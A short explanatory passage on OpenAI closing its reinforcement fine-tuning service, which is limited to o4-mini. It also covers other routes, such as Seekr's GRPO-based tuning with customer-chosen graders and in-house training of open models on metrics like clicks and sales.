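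OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service works only with o4-mini, a model from 2025, and the company is closing its fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that organisations new to fine-tuning could no longer start jobs. Active customers can start them until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on its developer forum. The closure may suggest that not many businesses were paying to train models on their own metrics, since high demand would have given OpenAI a strong reason to keep the service open, but the company could have other reasons for closing it.

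Businesses still have other ways to supply the metric. Seekr's *Reinforcement tuning* describes a service that uses GRPO and lets customers choose the graders, and a company with its own engineers can train an open model on any score it likes. Large online platforms are the most likely to do this because they already measure clicks and sales continuously, and they have little reason to publish their methods.
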